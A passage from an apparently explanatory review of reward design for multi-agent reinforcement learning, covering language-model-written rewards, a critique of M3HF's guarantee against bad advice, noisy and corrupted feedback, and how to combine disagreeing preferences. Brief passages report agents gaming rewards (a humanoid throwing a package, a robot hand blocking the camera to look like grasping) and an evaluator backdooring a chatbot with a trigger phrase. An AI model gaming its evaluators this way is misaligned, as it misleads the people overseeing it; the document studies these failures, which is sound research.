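$$S(R) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{m \in D} \frac{J_m(R) - J_m^{\text{default}}}{\max(|J_m^{\text{default}}|,\, 1)}$$

where *D* is the set of development scenarios and $J_m$ is the average task return in scenario *m*. Suppose a program raises returns from 100 to 130 in one kitchen and from 80 to 100 in another, but lowers them from 200 to 190 in a third. The changes are +30%, +25% and −5%, so the program scores about 17%. A program can win even if it makes one kitchen slightly worse.

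During development, the model analyzed recordings from one kitchen and found that the cooks had left the second pot empty through eight episodes. It wrote a reward that accounted for demand and shared some of the credit for production. The cooks then used both pots, and average deliveries rose from nine to twelve.

The other example was a battle of five marines against six. Marines trained with the model's first reward draft won 22 of 256 battles, or 8.6%. The model examined the combat records and found that the marines were missing chances to fire. It removed the penalty that each marine received for its own losses, kept a shared reward for preserving the team and revised several other terms. An individual penalty can give a marine a reason to hang back while its teammates fight. Marines trained with the new draft won 238 battles, or 93.0%. Training used the same single random seed for both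 drafts, and GARDEN finally selected a different program.

The two hidden kitchens were Forced Coordination, where GARDEN's program produced the 58.2% gain over the default rewards, and Counter Circuit, where the gain was 52.5%. For combat, Urgun also compared GARDEN with two simpler searches that gave the model only standard training statistics. The table shows the win rates.

| Reward | 10 marines against 11 | 10 random units on each side | Average | Calls to the language model |
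|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 27.3% | 74.6% | 51.0% | – |
| Search modelled on Eureka | 87.6% | 70.8% | 79.2% | 18 |
| Search with fixed reports | 91.2% | 77.1% | 84.2% | 18 |
| GARDEN | 96.1% | 83.6% | 89.9% | 155 |

Urgun trained ten teams with different seeds for each result, so the selected programs clearly work better than the defaults in these scenarios. But Urgun ran only one reward search per condition. Another search might have found a better or worse program, so GARDEN's lead of 5.7 points over the search with fixed reports is hard to interpret. That simpler search also achieved about 85% of GARDEN's improvement with far fewer calls.

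Urgun compared GARDEN with default rewards, not with rewards an expert had tuned for these scenarios. The default kitchen reward gives a cook 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for fetching a dish when the team needs one and 5 for picking up cooked soup. Urgun kept these bonuses constant, although the software's standard settings phase them out during training. An engineer with the same number of trial runs might have improved considerably on the default rewards. Urgun also discloses that one of the two hidden combat scenarios had appeared in pilot experiments.

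The search takes up to 150 million time steps of simulation per family, compared with about 5 million for M3HF's whole training run. Testing six candidates on three scenarios takes 18 training runs, and the trial runs can add 12 more, at about 5 million steps each. Reusing the program in many kitchens would spread this computation across them.

### Revising the reward during training

GARDEN settles on a reward before the final training begins, but agents may need different guidance as they improve. Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026), in *LLM-ALSO*, let language models revise the reward along the way. Their agents collect food on a grid and sometimes have to do so together. One model diagnoses what is going wrong, and another adjusts a potential function

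$$\Phi = \sum_k w_k\, \phi_k$$

Each $\phi_k$ measures one kind of progress, such as exploring the grid, approaching food or getting ready to collect it together. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1.

Before changing the reward, the software copies the current agents. Some copies train briefly with the proposed rewards, and one continues with the old reward as a control. The software adopts a proposed reward only if the copy trained with it does better than the control and the improvement is stable.

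This solves a problem with M3HF's weight adjustment, which can credit advice for improvements that came from additional training. Suppose a team scores 40, and after more training it would score 50 with a new reward or 55 with the old one. M3HF would increase the new reward's weight because the score rose from 40 to 50. LLM-ALSO would keep the old reward because it leads to the higher score. However, a brief trial could lead LLM-ALSO to reject a reward whose benefits take longer to appear.

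Wu and colleagues found that agents learned faster and performed the task better with their method than with the task reward alone, a fixed shaping reward, or a reward that one language model chose at the start. They don't claim the usual guarantee for potential-based shaping, because their potential can depend on a record of earlier events as well as the current state.

*CRAFT* goes further and uses a language model to divide a difficult task for two robots into stages and write a reward for each. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, then checks whether the robots have completed the stage and suggests changes if they haven't. When two robot arms failed to lift a pot by the required 5 cm, its feedback was that the reward for lifting was too weak compared with the reward for keeping the pot level. The revised reward raised the weight on lifting from 80 to 200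 and cut the weight on keeping the pot level from 2 to 1, and the arms then completed the stage.

| Task for two robots | Environment's own reward | Eureka | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through a narrow gate without colliding | 0.6% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Balance a seesaw while one robot climbs it | 0% | 15.0% | 59.3% |
| Lift a pot and keep it level | 1.3% | 41.3% | 94.7% |

These success rates are averages of the best three trials out of five, which makes the methods look more reliable than they are. Two of CRAFT's five seesaw trials never succeeded, so its average over all five is about 36%. The stages seem to help most on the seesaw and pot tasks, which involve several steps. On the gate task, Eureka did slightly better without them.

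The vision-language model judged 30 of 35 final rollouts correctly (85.7%). It rejected five of the 12 successful policies but accepted no failed ones. Rejecting a successful policy wastes training time but is safer than accepting a failed one. A gate policy transferred to two real four-legged robots succeeded in 65% of 20 runs.

### Human and model comments in a racing game

The clearest comparison of human and model feedback involves a single learning agent. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained a car to race against 19 game-controlled opponents. The instruction was to win while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. The search for a reward function had no numerical measure of success.

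In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward programs and the software trained cars with five of them. GPT-4.1 picked the best car by comparing videos and driving data. In one version a person then commented on that car, and in another a language model did. GPT-4o used the comments in the next round. A third version used human comments but only one reward program per round.

Ma and colleagues ran each version ten times. They counted a final car as valid if its time in collisions and time off the track stayed within limits. The limits came from five cars trained with the expert-designed reward for GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent.

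| Comments from | Rewards trained per round | Valid cars | Cars that outperformed GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 5 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| A person | 1 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| A language model | 5 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

If human and model comments were equally good, a difference as large as ten valid cars against three would occur only about three times in 1,000. GPT-4.1 picked the car in both versions, so its ability to pick can't explain the gap, which seems to come from the comments. The model was also quite good at picking, agreeing with human judges 74% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 79% of the time.

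One of the researchers gave all the human comments, so the result doesn't show that a newcomer would do as well. The models are also long out of date. GPT-6.1 Sol's diagnosis of the marines suggests that newer models can find such problems from detailed records, but Urgun did not compare the diagnosis with a person's.

### Will language models replace reward engineering?

*The End of Reward Engineering* (January 2026) argues that handwritten rewards for teams are becoming obsolete. It argues that words can express more than a numerical reward, that a language model can revise the reward as the agents change, and that a goal in ordinary language is easier for people to check.

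Much of the paper's evidence came from single robots, including the finding that Eureka's rewards beat expert rewards on 83% of 29 tasks. GARDEN and the study by Urgun and Gungor now provide some evidence for teams. The paper is more cautious than its title suggests, and predicts that in the near future engineers will refine rewards drafted by language models. It warns that an instruction to cooperate could mean sharing resources, keeping out of each other's way or actively helping, so different models may write very different rewards from it.

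A more basic objection is that most of these systems optimise a success measure that someone has already chosen. GARDEN selects programs by task return, and LLM-ALSO uses the task reward to decide which changes to keep. The language model designs the shaping reward, but a person still decided that the success measure would count deliveries and not collisions.

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking up to a package, staying in contact with it and pushing it to a target. Eureka selected rewards by success rate, which depended only on where the package ended up, and it produced a humanoid that threw the package to the target.

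Their own method uses a vision-language model to judge whether videos follow the written instruction. Across four humanoid tasks, it scored 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, but its success rate was slightly lower. In the package task, the humanoid at first leaned on the box with its torso, and later rewards required contact with both hands.

This weakens the objection, since the success measure no longer has to be a formula. But GPT-4.1 gave the scores for following instructions, so they show that one model rated behaviour well after another model had helped to shape it. They don't show that people approved of it. Someone also has to write the instruction, and the model can't enforce a preference that the person forgot to mention. Having a model write the code doesn't settle who should make these choices.

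### What a fair cost comparison would need

None of the studies described here compares automated design with human advice at equal cost. The Gran Turismo experiment comes closest, because the human and model versions with five rewards per round trained the same number of cars. However, it doesn't include the cost of the person's time or the language model calls.

Training can require far more resources than either. A full GT Sophy training run takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each trial car trained for a fifth as long, so the 20 trial cars in one search would need about 40 days on that equipment. A search with human comments and one reward per round needed only about eight days for its trial cars, and still produced valid cars more often than the larger search with model comments. In a fast kitchen simulation, extra training runs take much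 less computing time, so a large automated search could be the better choice.

*The End of Reward Engineering* proposes an experiment, not yet run, that would count both human hours and calls to a language model. The experiment would compare language models with expert reward designers, not with people who watch the agents and give advice.

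## Mistaken, noisy and malicious feedback

The people in most of these experiments meant well and knew the task. If a wider group helps design rewards, some of their feedback will be useless, wrong or dishonest, and a defence against one of these problems may fail against another. The table shows four people who watch the kitchen.

| Kind of feedback | Example | Do more answers help? |
|---|---|---|
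| Empty advice | "Great work, carry on" | No, but ignoring the advice costs nothing |
| Random mistakes | Clicks on the wrong clip one time in ten | Yes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out |
| Consistent misunderstanding | Thinks that a cook who stands at a cutting board is idle | No, because they repeat the mistake |
| Sabotage | Prefers failed deliveries, but only when the plate starts on the left | Only if most of them come from honest people |

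If 80% of careful viewers prefer clip A to clip B, the Bradley-Terry model puts the clips' total rewards 1.39 apart, as in the earlier example with ten people. If random slips reverse 10% of the answers, 74% choose A and the difference shrinks to 1.05. The reward model still ranks the clips correctly, and collecting more answers reduces the uncertainty. But if all the viewers mistake chopping for idling, 80% may choose the wrong clip, and more answers then strengthen the evidence for the wrong ranking.

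A check against the task reward could catch that misunderstanding, because cooks who avoid the cutting boards can't make a salad. But it couldn't catch a mistake about something the task reward doesn't measure, such as smooth teamwork.

### M3HF's claim about bad advice

M3HF uses such a check when it adjusts the weights of its rewards. Wang and colleagues claim that, as a result, the agents keep the benefits of good advice and bad advice costs them at most one limited loss. Their proposition covers any sequence of advice, which would include sabotage:

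$$J(\pi_K) - J(\pi_0) \ge \sum_{j=1}^{n(K)} \Delta r_{i_j} - (\delta - \epsilon)$$

Here $J$ is performance on the task reward, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi_K$ are the agents' policies at the start and after *K* generations. The sum covers the gains from the $n(K)$ generations in which performance rose. The constant δ is the limited loss, and it must not depend on *K*.

The analysis makes three main assumptions:

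- Every reward stays within a fixed limit.
- With enough training on a fixed reward, the agents come within ε of the best possible performance under that reward.
- The measured change in performance between generations matches the true change.

The second assumption is demanding. If 5,000 episodes were enough for the agents to get that close, IPPO could learn the task without any advice. The sign of ε also looks wrong, since a larger ε means less successful training but makes the guarantee stronger. The last line of the proof leaves ε out.

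A simple sequence of scores reveals a more serious problem:

| | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Change | – | −40 | +40 | −40 | +40 |

The two gains add up to 80, but the agents finish where they started. The proposition therefore requires 0 ≥ 80 − (δ − ε), so δ must be at least 80 + ε. After ten such swings, δ would have to be at least 400 + ε, and this bound keeps growing with the number of swings, so no constant δ is large enough for every case.

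The first step of the proof is mistaken. It adds up the differences between successive "milestones", the generations in which performance rose, and treats each difference as equal to the gain in that generation. In the example, performance rises by 40 in generation 2 but is still no higher than at the start.

### Measuring gains from the previous milestone

Measuring each gain from the previous milestone fixes the arithmetic. Both gains in the example become zero, which matches the lack of progress. However, gains can now be negative. If performance goes 100, 60, 80, 40, 60, it rises twice, but each rise ends 20 below the previous milestone. The gains sum to −40, so the proposition no longer guarantees that the agents keep earlier benefits.

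Counting only new performance records as milestones would avoid negative gains. But the proof would then have to show that performance never falls more than δ below its record, no matter how much bad advice is given.

The second step of the proof is supposed to show this, on the grounds that bad advice loses weight after performance drops, so the agents' policies remain "largely unchanged". But M3HF lowers the newest reward's weight by only a small fixed amount, and each new piece of advice starts with a substantial weight. Suppose the red cook gets bad advice at four pauses in a row and the score falls every time. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, as in the earlier onion example, bad advice would make up 36% of the weight in red's reward after the first pause, then 52%, 64% and 73% after the next three.

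The claim would be more plausible if the software removed bad advice completely after one generation and the agents could then recover fully, but the published rules don't guarantee either.

### How large the allowed loss is

Wang and colleagues also give a formula for the largest possible δ. After one useful piece of advice, with α = 0.9 and the largest reward differences they allow, it simplifies to

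$$\delta \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma} \cdot \frac{R_{\max}}{4}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward at any time step. A delivered salad earns 200, so with γ = 0.99 the limit is 200 × 50 = 10,000. A team that delivers the salad at time step 80 scores only 242 more than one that stands still. The limit is about 41 times as large, so it would allow bad advice to wipe out everything the cooks had learned.

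Even this limit depends on a faulty lemma, according to which a slight change in the combined reward can only slightly reduce the agents' performance on the task reward. Suppose a cook can either help or wander at every time step. The task reward is 10 for helping and 0 for wandering, while the reward from bad advice is 0 for helping and 10 for wandering.

| Weight of the task reward | Combined reward for helping | Combined reward for wandering | Best choice |
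|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 5.1 | 4.9 | Help |
| 49% | 4.9 | 5.1 | Wander |

The combined reward for each choice changes by only 0.2, so the lemma limits the loss to 0.4 per time step, but the cook loses 10. The usual version of this result measures the loss using the combined reward, and that loss is small.

The proposition doesn't show that M3HF's weight adjustment limits the damage from bad advice. The adjustment may still be useful in practice, and removing it lowered scores in the earlier test.

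### The "Nothing to improve" experiment

Wang and colleagues also tested poor feedback on the three-vegetable salad in layout B, simulating it at every pause. In one example, the cooks were coordinating badly, but the feedback praised them for making two salads and added "Nothing to improve". The agents finished slightly below IPPO, which Wang and colleagues regard as support for their proposition.

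The false praise named no cook whose behavior should change, no item to fetch and no action to take, so the language model had nothing to put into a reward template. If the model had responded with a reward of zero, the best policy would have stayed the same. A program that discarded the feedback would have matched IPPO without any weight adjustment.

Misleading advice steers the agents toward the wrong behavior. For example, "Everyone should stay away from the cutting boards" fits the distance template with the sign reversed, and cooks that followed it could never make a salad.

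The cooks' scores also had little room to fall. In the comparison with IRAT, IPPO scored only 27.4 in this kitchen, and the poor feedback began before the cooks had received any good advice. A better test would give good advice at the first two pauses and misleading advice at the next two, with some teams trained with weight adjustment and others without it. The difference in their performance would show how much the adjustment protects against misleading advice.

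### Random errors in the boat swarm

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of random mistakes in their boat-swarm study, where a script labels each defending boat good or poor. They made a fixed share of the labels incorrect and measured how accurately the reward model predicted preferences.

| Rule | No wrong labels | 1% wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.0% |
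| Crossing | 99.3% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Assignment | 94.7% | 92.5% | 91.4% | 91.0% |

Accuracy fell by at most 4.3 percentage points, but the error rate for the crossing rule rose from 0.7% to 5%.

The software probably helped by comparing boats only when one has a good label and the other a poor one. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a good boat and a poor boat both get the right label 81% of the time, and the software compares them correctly. Both get the wrong label 1% of the time, which reverses the comparison. In the remaining 18% of cases they get the same label, so the software doesn't compare them. Only about 1.2% of the comparisons it makes between such boats are therefore backwards. Wrong labels also produce some comparisons between equally good boats, but these errors have no consistent direction.

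Getting 10% of the labels wrong is therefore much less harmful here than reversing 10% of the comparisons would be. An evaluator who always marked down the boat furthest from the island would do more harm, because those errors wouldn't cancel out. Kim and colleagues also didn't train any boats with the noisy reward models, so the effect on the boats' behaviour is unknown.

### Errors that follow a pattern

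People are more likely to make mistakes on some clips than on others. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when errors follow such a pattern. They trained single simulated robots with RIME, a method that treats answers as probable mistakes when they disagree strongly with the reward model's predictions, and can reverse those answers.

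The table shows average returns with 30% wrong answers from a simulated teacher. Higher is better.

| Which answers were wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Those the reward model was least sure about | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Mainly those where the robots' joint forces differed a lot | 625 | 440 | 216 |

Results varied widely over the five runs of each experiment, but some of the gaps were large. Performance on HalfCheetah was much worse when the mistakes fell on close calls, which are hard for RIME to detect because the model has no strong prediction for them to contradict. Performance on Walker was better with both patterns than with random errors. A method's success against random mistakes therefore poorly predicts how it will handle patterned ones. Methods that don't try to remove errors also often outperformed RIME.

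Systematic errors sometimes do little damage. In a task where a cart balances a pole, a small vision-language model gave the wrong answer 45.8% of the time, yet the agent still reached a return of −201. With random errors at the same rate, the return was −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes involved nearly identical pictures, where a wrong answer matters little.

Other defences use extra information. *TREND* (2025) uses some demonstrations and three reward models that select training labels for one another. In a simulated hammering task with 40% wrong labels, about 80% of the labels it selected were correct. *MAVRL* (2026) combines four types of feedback, which made learning more robust to errors in three of them, but bad demonstrations remained a weakness.

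None of this helps much if every source of feedback misses the same thing. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Evaluators saw only a flat image, so the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that learning from people with a partial view can reward behaviour that only looks good. In the robot example, a second camera angle would probably have helped more than a second evaluator with the same view.

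### Sabotage and corrupted datasets

A saboteur can choose which answers to falsify. Casper and colleagues describe how an evaluator could train a chatbot to misbehave by preferring harmful answers whenever a particular phrase appears, but they consider it unclear how feasible such attacks are. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies people who misreport their preferences to pull the result towards their own goals, without necessarily wanting the system to fail.

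*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, by Nika, Mandal and colleagues, offers guarantees for teams that learn from a fixed dataset. Each entry contains two recordings and, for each agent, an answer about which one was better for it. An attacker who can see the whole dataset may change the recordings and answers in a share ε of the entries, where ε is below one half. With 2,000 entries and ε = 5%, the attacker can pick the 100 entries where changes do the most damage.

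The guarantees limit the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by changing only its own policy. The gap is zero at a Nash equilibrium. How quickly it can grow depends on what the recordings cover, as in Zhang and colleagues' work on uncorrupted data.

| Coverage of the clean data | How the limit grows with ε | Effect of cutting ε from 4% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: all kinds of joint behaviour | Almost in proportion to ε | Corruption term falls to about a quarter |
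| Unilateral: an equilibrium and every change one agent could make alone | In proportion to √ε | Corruption term falls to half |

The limits also include a sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The corruption term doesn't shrink, because an attacker who controls 5% of the data can rewrite more entries in a larger dataset. The √ε result matches earlier single-agent results, including those in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024).

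### How the estimator removes suspicious answers

The method estimates each agent's reward with a procedure called trimmed maximum likelihood:

1. It filters out recordings whose features look abnormal.
2. It finds the share 1 − ε of the entries that best fit the current reward estimate.
3. It fits a new reward to those entries alone.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the fit stops improving noticeably.

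Suppose the current estimate puts clip A 3 points ahead of clip B. An answer favouring A has a loss of 0.05 and one favouring B has a loss of 3.05, so the procedure will probably drop the answer favouring B. If A is only 0.1 points ahead, the losses are 0.64 and 0.74, and a false answer is hard to distinguish from an honest one. Each such false answer usually does less harm, but the HalfCheetah results show that many of them can be damaging.

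Trimming can also remove honest answers that are merely unusual, including those of people who sincerely disagree with the majority.

Because some corruption may remain, the method considers a range of rewards consistent with the data rather than a single estimate. It looks for policies with a small estimated gap between what each agent earns and what it could earn by deviating, using cautious estimates of the first and generous estimates of the second.

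### What remains unproven in practice

Nika and colleagues report no experiments. Their proofs assume that rewards and state changes are linear functions of known features, whereas most systems in this field use neural networks. The method also requires the value of ε, or at least an upper limit on it. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) similarly requires a limit on how many answers an attacker can flip. Someone who collects feedback from strangers would have to guess this number, and would leave false answers in the data if the guess were too low or throw away honest ones if it were too high.

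The guarantees may also be too loose to be useful. Under uniform coverage, the limit multiplies ε by at least $e^H$, where *H* is the number of time steps in a recording. For a 25-step recording, $e^H$ is about 72 billion. The limit for unilateral coverage contains $H^{5/2}$ instead, which is 3,125 for the same recording. Even if all the unstated constants in this limit were 1, it would rule out the worst possible result only if the attacker had changed fewer than about one entry in 4,000. It is also unknown whether a better method could improve on √ε under unilateral coverage.

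Computation is another obstacle, because the two methods that look for a Nash equilibrium check every combination of the agents' policies. If three cooks each had five actions and faced ten situations, there would be about 10²¹ combinations, even excluding policies that choose actions at random. Nika and colleagues therefore add a faster method that looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, agents may coordinate through a shared random signal, and none can expect to gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. The faster method keeps the √ε dependence, but nobody has yet reported testing it on a task like the kitchen.

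A small gap also doesn't guarantee good teamwork, as the example of the two cooks at the wall showed. Because the method is designed to recover the judgments in the uncorrupted answers, it would also preserve any misunderstanding the honest evaluators share.

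## Disagreement among people and the choice of goal

Careful, honest people can want different things from the same team of agents. Defences against bad feedback don't account for this, because they assume that there is a right answer to recover. When people disagree in this way, it matters whether they are only helping the agents reach a goal that someone else has set or deciding what the goal should be.

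"Broader participation" can mean that more people help reach a goal or that more people help choose it. In their impact statement, Wang and colleagues write that M3HF "democratizes" the development of multi-agent systems. M3HF does let more people help train the agents, but the task reward stays fixed and determines which advice keeps its influence.

### A request for a safer kitchen

Suppose the agents deliver the three-vegetable salad at time step 80 and score 222. A professional cook watches a rollout and writes, "Don't walk behind someone who is chopping." The agents learn to take longer routes and deliver at time step 120, which scores 218.

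The score has dropped by less than 2%, but M3HF's weight adjustment does not depend on the size of a change, so the request loses as much weight as advice that stopped the agents from making any salads.

The same request would probably have gained weight if the cook had made it at the first pause, when practice alone was raising the score, or built up influence if the cook had repeated it. The cook's influence therefore depends on when and how often they ask, not on whether safety is worth 40 time steps.

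Settling that question requires changing the task reward. If the faster team walks behind a chopping cook four times per salad and the slower team never does, a penalty of more than 1 point each time gives the slower team the higher score. In M3HF, only the person who writes the task reward can add that penalty.

This restriction also protects the task. M3HF can't distinguish a sensible request for safety from sabotage, because both lower the score. HuGE has a similar trade-off, since people's answers guide the robot's exploration but can't change its goal. When a method learns the whole reward from comparisons, people can change the goal. If they prefer clips of the careful team, the agents learn to be careful. It is then hard to decide whose preferences to use.

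### Training a rule to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) made people's votes the goal. They trained a single agent to divide money among groups of four people, and the voters were the people affected by its decisions.

In each of ten rounds, four players receive coins and choose how many to put into a common fund. One player, called the head, always receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players.

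Suppose the head puts in 5 of its 10 coins and the others put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6, and three traditional rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Basis for dividing the fund | Head receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

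Equal shares encourage players to contribute nothing and rely on what the others contribute. The libertarian rule preserves the head's advantage. The liberal egalitarian rule returns only half of the head's contribution here, so the head has little reason to contribute.

Koster and colleagues searched for a more popular rule in four steps:

1. They used about 4,000 records from pilot games to train neural networks that imitated human players.
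2. They gave these virtual players a voting rule. In the pilots, the best predictor of people's votes was their payout relative to the coins they had received. A virtual player therefore votes for rule A over rule B with probability
$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(y_A - y_B)}}$$
where $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the player's total relative payouts under the two rules.
3. A reinforcement learning agent adjusted its rule to win as many virtual votes as possible against a rival.
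4. New people played under the trained rule and a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play again for money. Their data could improve the virtual players for another cycle.

The chance of playing a rule again equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their preference.

| Rival | Votes for the trained rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 (66.2%) |
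| Libertarian | 450 of 740 (60.8%) |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) |
| Rule trained on purely self-interested virtual players | 421 of 736 (57.2%) |
| People trained for about an hour to divide the fund | 62.4% of 244 players |

The paper reports 4,776 participants in its first three experiments. It reports 2,508 for the experiment in the first three rows, although the votes in those rows add up to 3,260.

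The trained rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Its lead over that rule disappeared when starting coins were most unequal. It then won 47.4% of the votes, and the difference between the two was not reliable.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting can lead to a "tyranny of the majority". In this game, the richest player, called the head, had some protection because it could stop contributing. It did so under the rule trained on self-interested players, which paid mainly the three poorer players, and even they suffered as the fund shrank. A person who is outvoted on what should happen in the kitchen has no similar way to put pressure on the majority.

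Another limitation of the voting formula is that virtual players' votes depend only on their own payouts, so the agent couldn't learn that some people might vote for a rule because it treats others fairly. Real participants could still vote that way in the final tests.

### Later experiments with votes and fixed goals

A researcher still had to choose the rival rules for training. *HCMD-zero* (2022) avoids this by starting with a random rule. People play two games under this rule and vote for one, and the software trains the next version using simulated players that imitate them. According to *Deep mechanism design*, a review by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), the rule produced after about seven cycles was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

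Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, replaced votes with a goal they set themselves, the total money that players take home. Their dataset covers 4,952 people. In each round, an agent allocates resources from a common pool to four players, who decide how much to pay back. Repayments grow by 40%, but the pool can run out if players keep too much.

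In the first experiment, the agent's rule left players with about 150% more than the best handwritten rule did. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule based on what the agent had learned. It mixes equal shares with shares proportional to each player's last repayment. The weight on equal shares is $(R/200)^{22}$, where *R* is the size of the pool and 200 is its maximum. At 190 units the weight is about 32%, but at 150 it is only 0.2%, so players who repay little receive little until the pool has recovered.

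In a later test with 80 groups per rule, a retrained agent produced more money in total, while a simple rule divided it more equally. Players preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. The comparison somewhat favoured the simple rule, because the instructions explained how it worked but described only the agent's aim. Even so, the players' preference suggests that they cared about more than total earnings.

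### Three people and one kitchen

Suppose three people use a 0-to-10 scale to rate three ways the agents could work in the kitchen. Ana and Ben mostly want quick salads, and Chloe mostly wants safety.

| Team behaviour | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 8 | 7 | 1 | 5.3 | 1 |
| Slow down near the cutting boards | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Always keep well apart | 5 | 3 | 10 | 6.0 | 3 |

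Keeping well apart is best on average, a majority prefers rushing to either alternative, and slowing down near the boards is best for the worst-off person. More feedback wouldn't resolve this, because all three people have already said exactly what they want.

The average also depends on everyone using the scale in the same way. If Chloe's honest rating for keeping apart were 7, its average would be 5.0 and rushing would win, but Chloe could change the outcome by exaggerating. A median is harder to manipulate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that people can't pull a median towards their own side of zero by exaggerating. Here, the median rating for keeping apart is 5 whether Chloe reports 7 or 10. But the median also favours rushing, so using it wouldn't help Chloe.

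Suppose the three people compare clips instead, and the software pools their answers. Rushing beats each alternative by two votes to one, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it a score ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than either alternative. Chloe's strong objection counts the same as a mild one would.

If two people always choose rushing and Chloe always rejects it, their pooled answers look the same as if all three slightly preferred rushing and each chose it two times out of three. A reward model trained on them can't separate a consistent minority from random mistakes. Recording who gave each answer and repeating some questions would help, because consistent rejections from Chloe would show a disagreement rather than a mistake.

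### One reward, several groups or one each

Training a separate reward model for each person keeps their preferences separate, but each model learns from only one person's answers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a compromise called PREC, which groups people with similar preferences and trains a reward model and a policy for each group.

The study concerns single agents, not teams, and its 30 users were simulated by scripts. They judged four kinds of simulated walking or running robot by labelling short clips good or bad. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, such as energy efficiency, stable posture and a regular gait.

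PREC first learns how the robots move from everyone's clips, without using the labels. It then alternates between assigning users to groups and updating the groups' reward models. Suppose a user labels three clips good, good and bad. Group 1's model gives these labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and group 2's model gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. The products are 0.336 and 0.09, so the user joins group 1 if PREC started with no preference between the groups. Each user also counts towards the other groups' models with a weight of 0.05, which keeps a model from relying on very few people.

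With 50 or 100 labels per user, PREC with three or five groups did better than both a single pooled reward and individual rewards. This held for average satisfaction, the geometric mean, and the average among the least satisfied 30% of users. The advantage largely remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

Another test on one robot varied the number of labels. With 10 to 50 labels per user, grouping users generally worked best, although the pooled reward did about as well for the least satisfied users when labels were scarce. With 500 labels per user, individual rewards had the highest average satisfaction. For 30 users, however, individual rewards at that level need 15,000 labels, compared with 1,500 at 50 labels per user, and produce 30 policies to check for safety instead of three or five.

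Separate policies suit products such as powered exoskeletons, which can behave differently for each wearer. They don't solve the problem in a shared kitchen, where Ana, Ben and Chloe all have to use the same team. Grouping people could still reveal, before anyone chooses a single policy, that Chloe wants something different. But someone has to choose the number of groups, and if there are too few, a small minority could be placed in a group that fits it badly.

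### When helping one group costs another

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit organisation, sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Its health workers also phone some of the women to encourage them to keep listening, but can't call everyone. A poor balance between preferences means that some women miss out on calls.

*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets a planner state a priority in ordinary language, such as a focus on women with low incomes. The method resembles Eureka, except that the language model judges its reward programs by which groups benefit in simulation, not by a success score. Behari and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

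In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) found that when a request named two priorities, such as older women and women with low incomes, the language model sometimes chose a reward that strongly favoured one group, or harmed one while helping the other. A request that named only low-income women as a priority reduced the benefit to highly educated women.

Their own method still uses a language model to write the programs, 20 per request, but software scores each program on every priority and an explicit rule picks the winner. The user chooses the rule from a family of averages:

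$$W_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score for priority *i* and *n* is the number of priorities. With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* approaches minus infinity, it becomes the lowest score. For the ratings of Ana, Ben and Chloe, both the ordinary average and the geometric mean favour keeping well apart. With *p* = −1, slowing down near the boards scores higher, at 5.0 against 4.7. The choice of *p* can therefore decide whose wishes prevail, but everyone can see which value was chosen.

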